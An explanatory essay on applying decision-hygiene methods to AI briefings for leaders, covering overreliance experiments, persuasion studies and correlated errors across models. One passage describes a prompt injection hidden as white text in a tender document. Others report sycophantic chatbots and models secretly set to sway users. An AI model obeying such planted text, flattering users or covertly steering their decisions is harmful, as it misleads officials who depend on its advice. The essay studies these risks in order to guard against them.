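# Decision hygiene for leadership teams that take advice from AI

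## What is decision hygiene, and why apply it to AI advice?

Decision hygiene is a set of routine steps that reduce errors in judgment without anyone knowing in advance which errors will occur. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the strategy professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term in their book *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), which deals mostly with doctors, judges, insurers and recruiters. Ministers, officials and executives now also take advice from AI systems, often as an AI briefing, which is a summary, analysis or recommendation that an AI system produced wholly or partly and that someone reads before deciding. Such a briefing can mislead in several ways, and its reader usually cannot tell which. Decision hygiene suits that situation because people can follow its steps without first identifying the error.

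The name comes from hand-washing. A doctor who recognises an infection can prescribe a drug for it, whereas people who wash their hands do not know which germs they are killing and, if the washing works, never find out. Kahneman and Sunstein both draw this comparison in interviews with Thought Economics. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony adds that the work is a little thankless, since nobody congratulates you for not catching the flu. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024), written for cancer doctors, quotes the book's own version, in which a patient credits the surgeon's skill for a successful operation and forgets that unwashed hands could have been fatal. Similarly, an organisation that adopts such steps cannot point to the disasters they prevented.

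### Bias and noise

Bias is error in the same direction each time. Noise is unwanted scatter between judgments that ought to agree. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein explain the difference in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* with teams at a shooting arcade. A biased team's shots cluster away from the target, so an onlooker could predict where the next one will land. A noisy team's shots are widely scattered. Two doctors' different diagnoses of the same patient are noise because they cannot both be right, but film critics' different reviews are not, because nobody needs critics to agree.

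Organisations tend to underestimate their noise. Evan Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* cites the book's example of an insurance company whose executives expected its underwriters to differ by about 10 percent on the same case, when they actually differed by about 55 percent. Sibony reports in the McKinsey interview that when an investment firm gave all its analysts the same company to value, any two valuations differed by 44 percent on average.

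Both kinds of error enter the total in the same way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a new rail depot will cost 60 million. Five officials, working separately, estimate 46, 50, 52, 54 and 58 million. Their errors are −14, −10, −8, −6 and −2. Squaring the errors stops overestimates and underestimates from cancelling out and makes large misses count for more. The squares add up to 400, so the mean squared error is 80. The average estimate is 52, so the bias is −8 and its square is 64. The estimates differ from that average by −6, −2, 0, 2 and 6. The mean of the squares of these differences is 16, and the noise is its square root, 4. The squared bias and the squared noise add up to the mean squared error of 80.

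If the minister takes the average, 52, the scatter disappears and the squared error falls from 80 to 64. Averaging can't remove the remaining 64, because all five officials were too optimistic. Kahneman told Thought Economics that independent judgments of one problem are guaranteed to reduce noise but leave bias intact.

### The main steps

The book sets out six principles:

- Treat accuracy as the goal of a judgment, and leave individual expression for elsewhere.
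- Think statistically, by asking how similar cases turned out before considering what is special about this one.
- Break the judgment into parts and assess each part separately, on facts, as a good interviewer scores a candidate's traits one at a time.
- Hold back intuition until those assessments are complete.
- Collect judgments from several people who have not influenced one another, and then consider combining them.
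- Compare cases with each other instead of rating each on an absolute scale, because "is A better than B?" produces less scatter than "is A a four?"

Kahneman calls independence the "real deep principle" in Conversable Economist's *Interview with Daniel Kahneman* (2022). The support for the list is uneven. The case for averaging is mathematical, and a long line of research into job interviews supports the advice to break up a judgment. There is much less evidence for applying the whole package to one-off strategic decisions, and Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that the book was "still green, not ripe". He also expects the steps to reduce bias. He argues that people jump to early conclusions and then look for confirmation, and that a structured process interrupts them. The mechanism is plausible, but he offers no measurement of it.

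### Why AI advice needs it

Advice from AI can be noisy as well as biased. Kahneman and Sunstein both say in the Thought Economics interviews that an algorithm is noise-free, because it gives the same answer when given the same problem twice, and Sunstein adds that it may still be biased. *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making* notes that other researchers dispute that algorithms are noise-free, and describes algorithmic bias as consistent, systematic error that often comes from flawed training data. Chatbots fit Kahneman's description less well than simpler algorithms do, because they normally choose their words with some randomness and can give a different recommendation when a question is reworded. But like a simpler algorithm, a single chatbot can advise everyone in the room, with the same biases each time.

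In the depot example, the five officials now read the same AI briefing, which gives a cost of 48 million, and each moves halfway towards that figure. Their estimates become 47, 49, 50, 51 and 53. The estimates are closer together, so the noise halves from 4 to 2, but their average is further from the true cost, so the bias grows from −8 to −10. Overall, the mean squared error rises from 80 to 104.

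They would also have trouble noticing. Kahneman and his co-authors recommend a "noise audit", in which colleagues judge the same case separately and someone measures how much their judgments vary. The audit is convenient because nobody has to know the right answer, but for the same reason it cannot detect bias. In this example it would show an improvement.

### Measuring how people use advice

Moving halfway is close to what people in experiments do with an adviser they think well of. The standard set-up is the judge-advisor system, which *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* credits to Sniezek and Buckley (1995). One person, the judge, gives an answer, then receives advice, then answers again and is free to change or keep the first answer. For numerical estimates, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

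weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

The official who started at 58, read 48 and ended at 53 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Ignoring the briefing would score 0 and adopting its figure would score 1. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. People moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality, whether or not the adviser deserved that reputation. Bailey and colleagues treat 50 percent as a rational weight if the advice is well-intentioned and independent of the recipient's own estimate. Slanted advice, meaning AI advice that favours one conclusion through training, the wording of the question or someone's intent,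 may well fail that condition.

The weight of advice shows how far people moved and leaves open whether they should have. For that the experimenter needs questions with known answers. Overreliance is accepting AI advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four outcomes for cases where the person and the AI begin on opposite sides:

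| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Changed to wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Kept | Correct self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Kept | Underreliance ("incorrect self-reliance") |
| Wrong | Right | Changed to right | Correct AI reliance |

The table has no row for cases where the first answer already matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used an older, less strict scoring method. It counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as overreliance, even if the first answer was also wrong. Two papers can therefore report different overreliance rates for the same behaviour.

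Any scoring method must show both how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice. A person who accepts everything gets a perfect mark whenever the AI is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how an overall score can make a practice look better than it is. Adding plain-language explanations to AI advice raised the share of trials on which people relied on it appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not make people any better at catching mistakes. When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within chance.

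The standard scoring also leaves out "I don't know", a response that leaders often ought to give. In the third study of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), with about 840 participants, wrong AI advice cut the share of questions on which people withheld judgment by 30 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 17 points, or by about 11 when something was at stake. Having something at stake did not measurably restore people's willingness to withhold judgment.

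People can learn to discount a bad adviser if they find out that it was wrong. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants saw the correct answer after each question and adjusted their reliance on the AI within a few rounds. According to the paper, such prompt and unambiguous feedback is probably uncommon outside the laboratory. A minister who approves a depot may wait years to learn its final cost, and will never learn what the option she rejected would have cost.

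AI briefings are also longer than the advice in these experiments. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that most of the experiments used systems that output a single label, which a person can accept or reject. A briefing runs to pages, and a reader who rejects its recommendation can still be influenced by which options it lists, how it orders the risks and what it leaves out.

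### Five ways AI input can mislead

Suppose the minister asks an AI system whether to approve the depot.

The simplest kind of failure is an unintended error. The AI system misreads a table, uses an outdated price index or cites a report that does not exist. A wrong figure looks just like the correct ones around it and is stated just as confidently, but someone who checks it against the original document has a fair chance of catching it.

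Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they appear to want to hear. It arises because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of answers, and people like to be agreed with. If a minister writes that she is inclined to approve a depot, the system may produce a briefing that supports approval and puts the objections in a short paragraph near the end. A sceptical colleague could get the opposite from the same system. To each of them, the briefing would seem like independent confirmation. Across the whole government these errors would look like noise, since they point in all directions, but for any one leader they are a bias towards what that leader already thought.

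A slant can also be built in, through the training data or through choices by the provider, the company that runs the AI system and receives the user's questions. Asking a neutral question does not remove it. Briefings may have headings for both sides and a measured tone, yet consistently put one kind of option slightly ahead or leave a certain supplier off the shortlist. A reader would find nothing to object to in a single briefing, because the pattern shows only across many briefings or in comparison with advice from a source without that slant. A provider may slant advice without noticing, but if it does so on purpose to change decisions, the result is manipulated advice.

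Outsiders can influence AI advice by tampering with its sources. Many AI systems search the web or read a folder of files before they answer, and anyone who can alter that material can alter the briefing. A bidder might publish false cost figures, or hide a line of white text in a tender document instructing AI systems to rank its bid first. Security researchers call the hidden instruction a prompt injection. This can happen even if the provider has done nothing wrong and the system is excellent. The minister receives a normal-looking briefing with working citations, and following a citation may only lead her to the planted figure.

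An impersonator lies about who is sending a message, and often adds a deadline. They might phone in a cloned voice that sounds like the finance minister's, or send an email in the permanent secretary's usual style saying that the attached summary has been cleared and needs a signature by six. The attached analysis may be flawless, so reading it more critically doesn't protect the recipient.

In judge-advisor experiments, the wrong advice mostly resembles honest error, scattered among right answers. Someone who tampers with a source or forges a message can corrupt the advice on the one decision that matters and leave everything else accurate, which also preserves the adviser's good reputation. Evidence that a practice reduces overreliance in the laboratory therefore doesn't show that it would stop such a person.

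### What counts as evidence for a practice

Nobody can see the errors that decision hygiene prevents, so testimonials from satisfied teams are weak evidence that it works. A useful test compares teams that follow the practice with similar teams that don't, preferably assigned at random. Without random assignment, the teams that adopt it may be careful ones that would have decided well anyway.

The test also needs an outcome that someone can score, such as a forecast that comes true or fails, or a problem with a known solution. Participants' trust in the AI is a poor substitute because, as Raees and Papangelis conclude, it does not show whether people rely on the system appropriately. Researchers therefore tend to study quizzes and small forecasts rather than mergers or troop deployments, which have no known correct answer and where nobody can see how the rejected option would have turned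 out.

Few experiments on AI advice use participants who resemble leaders. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers, and seven experiments used a simulated AI. Leaders also decide in groups, but Schultze and colleagues (2019) observed that research on advice had almost exclusively studied individuals. They knew of one published exception, which used pairs. Evidence on working professionals can differ considerably from laboratory results. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research on AI in the courts and concluded that AI has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Judges have experience and a professional habit of guarding their independence that online workers lack. But most of that research concerns risk scores, which are much less persuasive than a chatbot that can respond to objections.

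## How far can AI advice sway experienced decision-makers?

*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025, Harvard Business Review) describes a study in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of AI chipmaker Nvidia, consulted either ChatGPT or one another, and then forecast again. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate. The participants were unusually similar to the people who sit on leadership teams.

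*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment in which executives looked at a chart of Nvidia's recent price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT, and told the ChatGPT users not to talk to colleagues. When they revised their forecasts, the ChatGPT users raised theirs by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the other group's proved more accurate.

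The researchers also counted forecasts with decimals, which they took as a sign of overconfidence. These became more common after ChatGPT use and less common after discussion. This is a rough measure, since someone might copy a figure to the cent from a chatbot without feeling any surer of it.

The accuracy result is weaker than it looks, because all of the nearly 300 forecasters were scored against the same closing price, for one share in one month. If Nvidia had risen sharply that month, the same optimism would have counted as an improvement. The shift towards optimism is better supported, because many people made it independently. No group in the experiment reconsidered its forecasts alone, and none used ChatGPT and then talked with others. ChatGPT also had no live market data, which many systems can now look up.

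Other research suggests that the optimism was not limited to Nvidia. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models put too much weight on recent performance when they forecast share returns, although returns tend to reverse over short periods. The forecasts were also too optimistic compared with both past and later returns. According to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, the models show these biases despite their knowledge of the relevant concepts from behavioural finance, and rewording the prompt helps only modestly. If so, a board can't fix the problem by telling the chatbot to avoid optimism. A second director who consults the same system is also unlikely to catch it.

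Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest why the executives responded as they did. The detail and confidence of ChatGPT's answers impressed many of the executives, while people in a group held back extreme views for fear of looking naive. Both explanations seem plausible, but the experiment did not test them separately.

### Accepting an answer without checking it

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and goes on reasoning. The two Wharton School researchers ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Each person answered seven short puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball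 costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10 cents.

Participants with access to an AI assistant could consult or ignore it. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to give the right answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others, at random, each with a short explanation. The table shows the percentage of questions that people answered correctly in the first experiment (359 people, in a laboratory) and the third (450 people, online).

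| | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, reward and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, participants opened the chat on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed right advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time. The second figure probably overstates the AI's influence. Many people reach the tempting wrong answer unaided, and Shaw and Nave did not ask for an answer before the advice, so some who "followed" the AI would have given the same answer anyway. The fall in accuracy, from 45.8 to 31.5 percent, is a better measure of the harm.

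Right advice helped more than wrong advice hurt. It raised accuracy by 25.2 points in the first experiment, while wrong advice lowered it by 14.3. From these two numbers one can work out how often the AI has to be right before consulting it pays off on average. If p is the share of questions that the AI gets right, then

average change in accuracy = 25.2 × p − 14.3 × (1 − p)

which is zero when p is about 0.36. An assistant that was wrong more often than right would still have helped these participants, because they did so badly on their own. In the third experiment's reward group, people did much better unaided, and the same calculation gives about 0.53. So the more capable the decision-maker, the better the AI needs to be. The calculation assumes that people would rely on the assistant equally whatever its error rate, which is doubtful.

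The reward group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent in the group without rewards or feedback, but they still accepted it more often than not. Wrong advice also lowered their performance more, by about 19 points from their unaided level, compared with 12 in the other group. The unaided figures are less certain because each participant answered just one question without AI. Since the rewards and feedback came together, their separate effects are unknown. Leaders already have plenty at stake, but they usually lack immediate feedback on their decisions.

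In the first experiment, access to the AI also raised people's average confidence from 65.3 to 77.0 percent, even though about half the AI's answers were wrong. In the third experiment, which collected a rating after each answer, confidence was about the same whether the AI had been right or wrong. The answers people felt surer of were still right somewhat more often. But when an executive feels certain after consulting a chatbot, her certainty gives her colleagues only weak evidence that she is right.

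The second experiment, with 485 people, gave some of them only 30 seconds per question. Among those who used the AI at least twice, accuracy on questions with wrong advice was 20.4 percent without the time limit and 12.1 percent with it. When the AI was right, those under the time limit scored 71.3 percent, more than double the score of people under the same limit without AI. A deadline therefore makes good advice more useful but leaves little chance of recovering from bad advice, which helps an impersonator who demands a quick signature.

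Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as important for anyone who manages people. They may be, but the participants came from a university laboratory and an online panel, and a careful person could verify the answers to the puzzles in a minute or two. Managers deciding on a merger can't verify the answer this way, which could make them more suspicious of the AI or leave them with nothing to check it against.

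### When the AI gives its reasons

A natural remedy is to have the AI explain its recommendations, so that the reader can spot a bad argument. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a field experiment using real submissions to a competition for social projects. In total, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about which of 48 early-stage innovations should go forward. Some worked without AI, some saw only a language model's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

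Evaluators with AI were 19 percent more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when it recommended rejection. The D^3 Institute at Harvard reports that they failed submissions 9 percentage points more often than evaluators without AI. When the AI also gave a rationale, evaluators followed its recommendation even more often, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendation alone. Lane and colleagues found that people complied most when the rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. Evaluators apparently took a coherent rationale as a sign that the recommendation was sound.

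A later version of the paper reports worse results for the rationales. The 2025 version found that both kinds of AI help beat unaided screening, but the later version, which Wright (2026) quotes in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, found an improvement only from recommendations given without rationales. It also reports that evaluators who read rationales made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation, and turned down more projects that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The panel's view is a reasonable standard for a first screening, though it doesn't establish which projects would have succeeded.

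Leaders seldom learn how a rejected option would have turned out, so a board could use persuasive AI rationales to screen proposals for years and never discover which good ones it had rejected.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment separate from the competition. Written explanations somewhat increased people's reliance on AI predictions but made no substantial difference to how accurate their decisions were, however persuasive the text was. There were early signs that the more persuasive explanations made decisions worse.

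Explanations can still be useful if they show what the system actually used and people read them. In an experiment in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants played a lender who received an AI system's predictions of which borrowers would default. They were more likely to overrule the system when the explanation revealed that it marked down female or non-White borrowers. But participants whose bonus depended on repayment avoided looking at the explanations, apparently because they preferred not to know. A language model's rationale often doesn't show what the model used, because the model can write a fluent justification that has little to do with how it reached the recommendation.

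### Sycophancy, and a dispute in South Korea

The advice discussed so far was the same whoever asked for it, but a sycophantic AI's errors vary with the user. The main study is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), which examined 11 models and appeared in Science in 2026. In one of its experiments, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it with an AI system over eight rounds. Some talked to a system that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, while others talked to a version without that slant.

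The flattering version of the AI left people less willing to make amends and more inclined to depend on it. The dependence is more worrying for leaders, because it means that users do not stop using a flattering AI on their own. The experiment dealt with personal conflicts, not decisions about suppliers or budgets. Still, a lot of senior work consists of quarrels with colleagues, and a minister who asks a chatbot whether she was right to overrule her permanent secretary is in much the same position as the participants.

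In October 2026 South Korean politicians appeared to demonstrate sycophancy in public. President Lee Jae Myung had invited the heads of the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service to attend Cabinet meetings. The opposition objected that this would compromise the investigators' independence, since they might have to investigate the president. The Korea Times' *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* reports that Lee then posted answers from Google's chatbot Gemini under the heading "I asked Gemini". According to those answers, the claim that the two chiefs should stay away contradicts the Government Organization Act, which puts both bodies under the president's authority.

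President Lee's opponents asked Gemini too. Kim Jae-won, of the opposition People Power Party, asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in the investigators' neutrality, and reported that the answer warned it could. His colleague Yoon Sang-hyun told a parliamentary audit that an answer from Gemini had described regular attendance as inappropriate. The party's leader, Jang Dong-hyeok, turned to Lee's suspended criminal trials and said that Gemini's answer was that they should resume. Na Kyung-won, another of the party's lawmakers, accused the president of getting "a biased answer through a biased question".

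The episode doesn't establish that Gemini told each side what it wanted to hear. The politicians asked different questions. One was whether the law puts an agency under the president, and the other was whether its chief's presence might damage public trust, so both answers could be correct. The politicians also chose what to publish, and nobody knows how many unhelpful replies they discarded. Earlier messages in the same conversation, or chance, may have affected the answers. Nobody compared the full prompts under controlled conditions. That would require asking Gemini identical questions many times in fresh sessions, varying only the political side the user appears to be on, and counting how often the answer changed.

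The dispute also doesn't show that AI advice swayed the president. Lee said he had cited Gemini to expose a flaw in his critics' argument, not because he lacked the answer. His spokesman, Sung Ki-hong, said Lee had only checked facts about the law. The episode does show that politicians on both sides could get support they could publish from the same product within days, so an AI system's agreement with a leader is poor evidence for the leader's position. Colleagues would need to see the question, and ideally the answer to the opposite question, before giving the AI's agreement any weight.

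### Models secretly set to favour one side

Someone who wants to influence a decision can instruct a chatbot to favour a conclusion. *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports two sets of experiments in which Democrats and Republicans in the United States made political decisions after talking to a language model. They did not know whether the model had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither. The slanted models shifted both opinions and decisions, whether or not the slant matched the participant's own politics. People may be less wary of a hidden slant than of a newspaper whose opposing politics they already know.

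It takes little skill to set up a model to sway people's decisions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) tested AI agents on financial and emotional decisions. Some agents had only a hidden objective, and others also had a set of established psychological tactics for pursuing it. The agents without the tactics were nearly as effective, although the tactics helped somewhat in the financial scenarios. Leaders who check a briefing for manipulative language may therefore still miss manipulated advice.

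The most thorough evidence on AI persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, argued about it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each kind of human persuader moved opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI moved it.

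| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In the fourth experiment, AI and professional fundraisers tried to get people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus, and the fundraisers raised them by 6.6 percent.

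The AI seems to have won by writing more and replying faster. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable factual claims in a conversation, about 37 for the unrestricted AI and 12 for the restricted one, was closely correlated with how far opinion moved. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when they were getting more inaccurate ones. A long briefing full of figures has the same features. It may be worth asking for a short one, if only because a busy official can check 12 claims but will not check 37. Nobody has yet tested short briefings on officials, though, and they also leave out true and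 useful facts.

The word "expert" in the title refers to the persuaders. The people they persuaded were online survey participants, who mostly discussed policies they had no responsibility for. Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is a serious limitation for a campaign that needs votes next year, but it doesn't help a leader who signs a contract the same afternoon, before the effect has time to wear off.

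### Do expertise and warnings protect people?

Seniority alone does not seem to protect decision-makers from being swayed by AI advice. The executives in the Nvidia experiment moved towards ChatGPT's optimism, and the evaluators who screened innovations were experienced at the task. But probably few of the executives specialised in forecasting share prices, so their result is weak evidence of how a finance director would treat AI advice on her own company's accounts.

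Knowing the subject helps people resist persuasion a bit. In the policy conversations, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Shaw and Nave found that people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice in their first experiment, but they found no reliable link in the second. Trust in AI was a more consistent predictor, with people who trusted it more being more likely to follow it in both experiments. A leadership team might therefore learn more about its exposure by asking who relies on the chatbot most than who is most intelligent.

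The judges in Dyevre's review are the best evidence that professionals can resist AI advice, but they mostly received risk scores. The experiments with written rationales suggest that advice is harder to resist when it comes with reasons in prose.

General warnings seem weak. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Readers learn from a label that a machine wrote the text, but not which sentence to doubt. People in Shaw and Nave's third experiment received immediate and far more specific feedback, yet they still accepted most of the wrong advice.

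Leaders who refuse all AI advice would avoid its errors but lose the benefit of its correct answers. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants consulted the AI once or never. Without a time limit, they got 51.5 percent of the questions right, and it made no measurable difference whether the AI's answer was right or wrong. The more frequent users scored 20.4 percent when it was wrong and 80.0 percent when it was right. Any practice worth adopting therefore has to help leaders tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

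## Does asking several AI models give independent opinions?

Asking several AI models doesn't give fully independent opinions, because different models often make the same mistakes. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A second model can still be useful, mainly when it contradicts the first, since then at least one of them must be wrong.

### How much a second opinion can add

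Suppose the minister's office asks three AI systems a yes-or-no question and goes with the majority answer. Each system is right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2 percent of the time (0.8³) and exactly two are right 38.4 percent of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6 percent of the time. If the three systems always make the same mistakes, the second and third answers add nothing, and the majority is right only 80 percent of the time.

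Most real advisers fall somewhere in between. Error correlation is the degree to which two advisers go wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. It is 0 when one adviser's errors give no clue to the other's, and 1 when the two always err together. If r is the average correlation between the errors of n advisers, then

effective number of advisers = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If each adviser's errors have variance s² and each pair of advisers' errors has correlation r, the average of n advisers' errors has variance s² × (1 + (n − 1) × r) ÷ n. The average of m independent advisers' errors has variance s² ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula. Three advisers whose errors correlate at 0.56 count as about 1.4 independent advisers (3 ÷ 2.12). Ten count as about 1.7, and adding more can't raise the count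 above about 1.8 (1 ÷ 0.56).

The formula assumes that the advisers' errors are about equally large, that every pair is about equally correlated, and that someone averages the answers. It doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. It also leaves out any bias that all the advisers share on every question, because correlation measures only how errors vary around their average. So the five officials in the depot example could count as five independent advisers even though all of them were too optimistic.

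### How often models make the same mistakes

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three models from different providers: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model chose the better answer in 400 pairs of chatbot answers, and the models matched the reference choice 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would.

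Suppose an office asks two models the same two-option questions. Each model is right 92 percent of the time, and their errors correlate at 0.56. In 1,000 questions, the first model makes 80 mistakes. The second makes about 48 of the same mistakes and answers the other 32 questions correctly. It also gets about 32 questions wrong that the first gets right. If the office checked every disagreement, it would review about 65 questions and catch 32 of the first model's 80 mistakes. If the models' errors were independent, it would catch about 74. When the two models agree, their answer is right about 95 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for one model alone and more than 99 percent for two models that agree and have independent errors.

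The measured correlation may be somewhat too high, because any answer that differs from the reference choice counts as an error. If the reference choice is wrong, good models will all be marked wrong together. At 92 percent accuracy, a few bad reference choices would account for a large share of the errors.

Using models from different companies does not make their opinions independent. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different providers shared errors about as much as three of Google's Gemini models did with one another. The errors of leading models were much less correlated with those of small, weaker models, at 0.07 on average.

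*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of older models. It compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random picks. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies.

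Agreeing on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict doesn't show that advisers lack independence. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even independent advisers would often choose the same one, as people do on the bat-and-ball problem. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) reports a smaller excess, with pairs of models agreeing on their errors 42 to 44 percent of the time, 10 to 12 points above chance. Whether the two models shared a pre-training lineage made little difference.

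AI products from different companies may also be closely related. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two. Before relying on a second AI system, an office could run a similar test using a few dozen questions from its own field with known answers.

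Some leaders may prefer to have a second model check the first one's answer. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The checking model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes.

Many of leaders' questions call for a number, like the cost of the depot. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, gave 15 models 529 questions about quantities that can only be estimated. They split each error into the model's average error on that question and the random scatter of one answer around that average. Averaging a model's answers can remove only the scatter, which accounted for less than a tenth of the variance in a typical model. In the median case, the average of 30 answers from one model was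 therefore only 1.7 percent more accurate than a single answer.

Using different models helped a little more, but the models shared biases. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. These were small models that anyone can download, and they were often wrong by a factor of more than 100, so the sizes of their errors are a poor guide to the systems that ministries use. It is doubtful that stronger models would be more independent, given what Kim and colleagues found about accuracy.

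Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people chose. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and they were right on 90.9 percent of those. Nine independent models of the same accuracy would have been right on 99.99 percent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings.

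The table shows how many independent advisers each group was worth.

| Advisers | Task | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 leading models (Hossain and colleagues) | Choose the better answer | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 5 small models, each prompted in two ways (Hossain and colleagues) | Choose the better answer | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| 9 models from seven families (Kohli) | Compare two sentences | 0.39 | 2.2 |
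| 30 answers from different small models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Estimate a quantity | 0.59 | 1.65 |
| 30 answers from one small model (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | Estimate a quantity | 0.91 | 1.1 |

Forecasting questions have also produced a high correlation, but that result needs more caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found a mean error correlation of 0.77. All three models are now old. The measure is also a problem, because it defines error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Two forecasters who know nothing and always say "about 50 percent" would both have errors near −0.5 when the event happens and near +0.5 when it doesn't. Their errors would correlate almost perfectly, even though they share no particular misconception.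 Some of the 0.77 must come from this effect.

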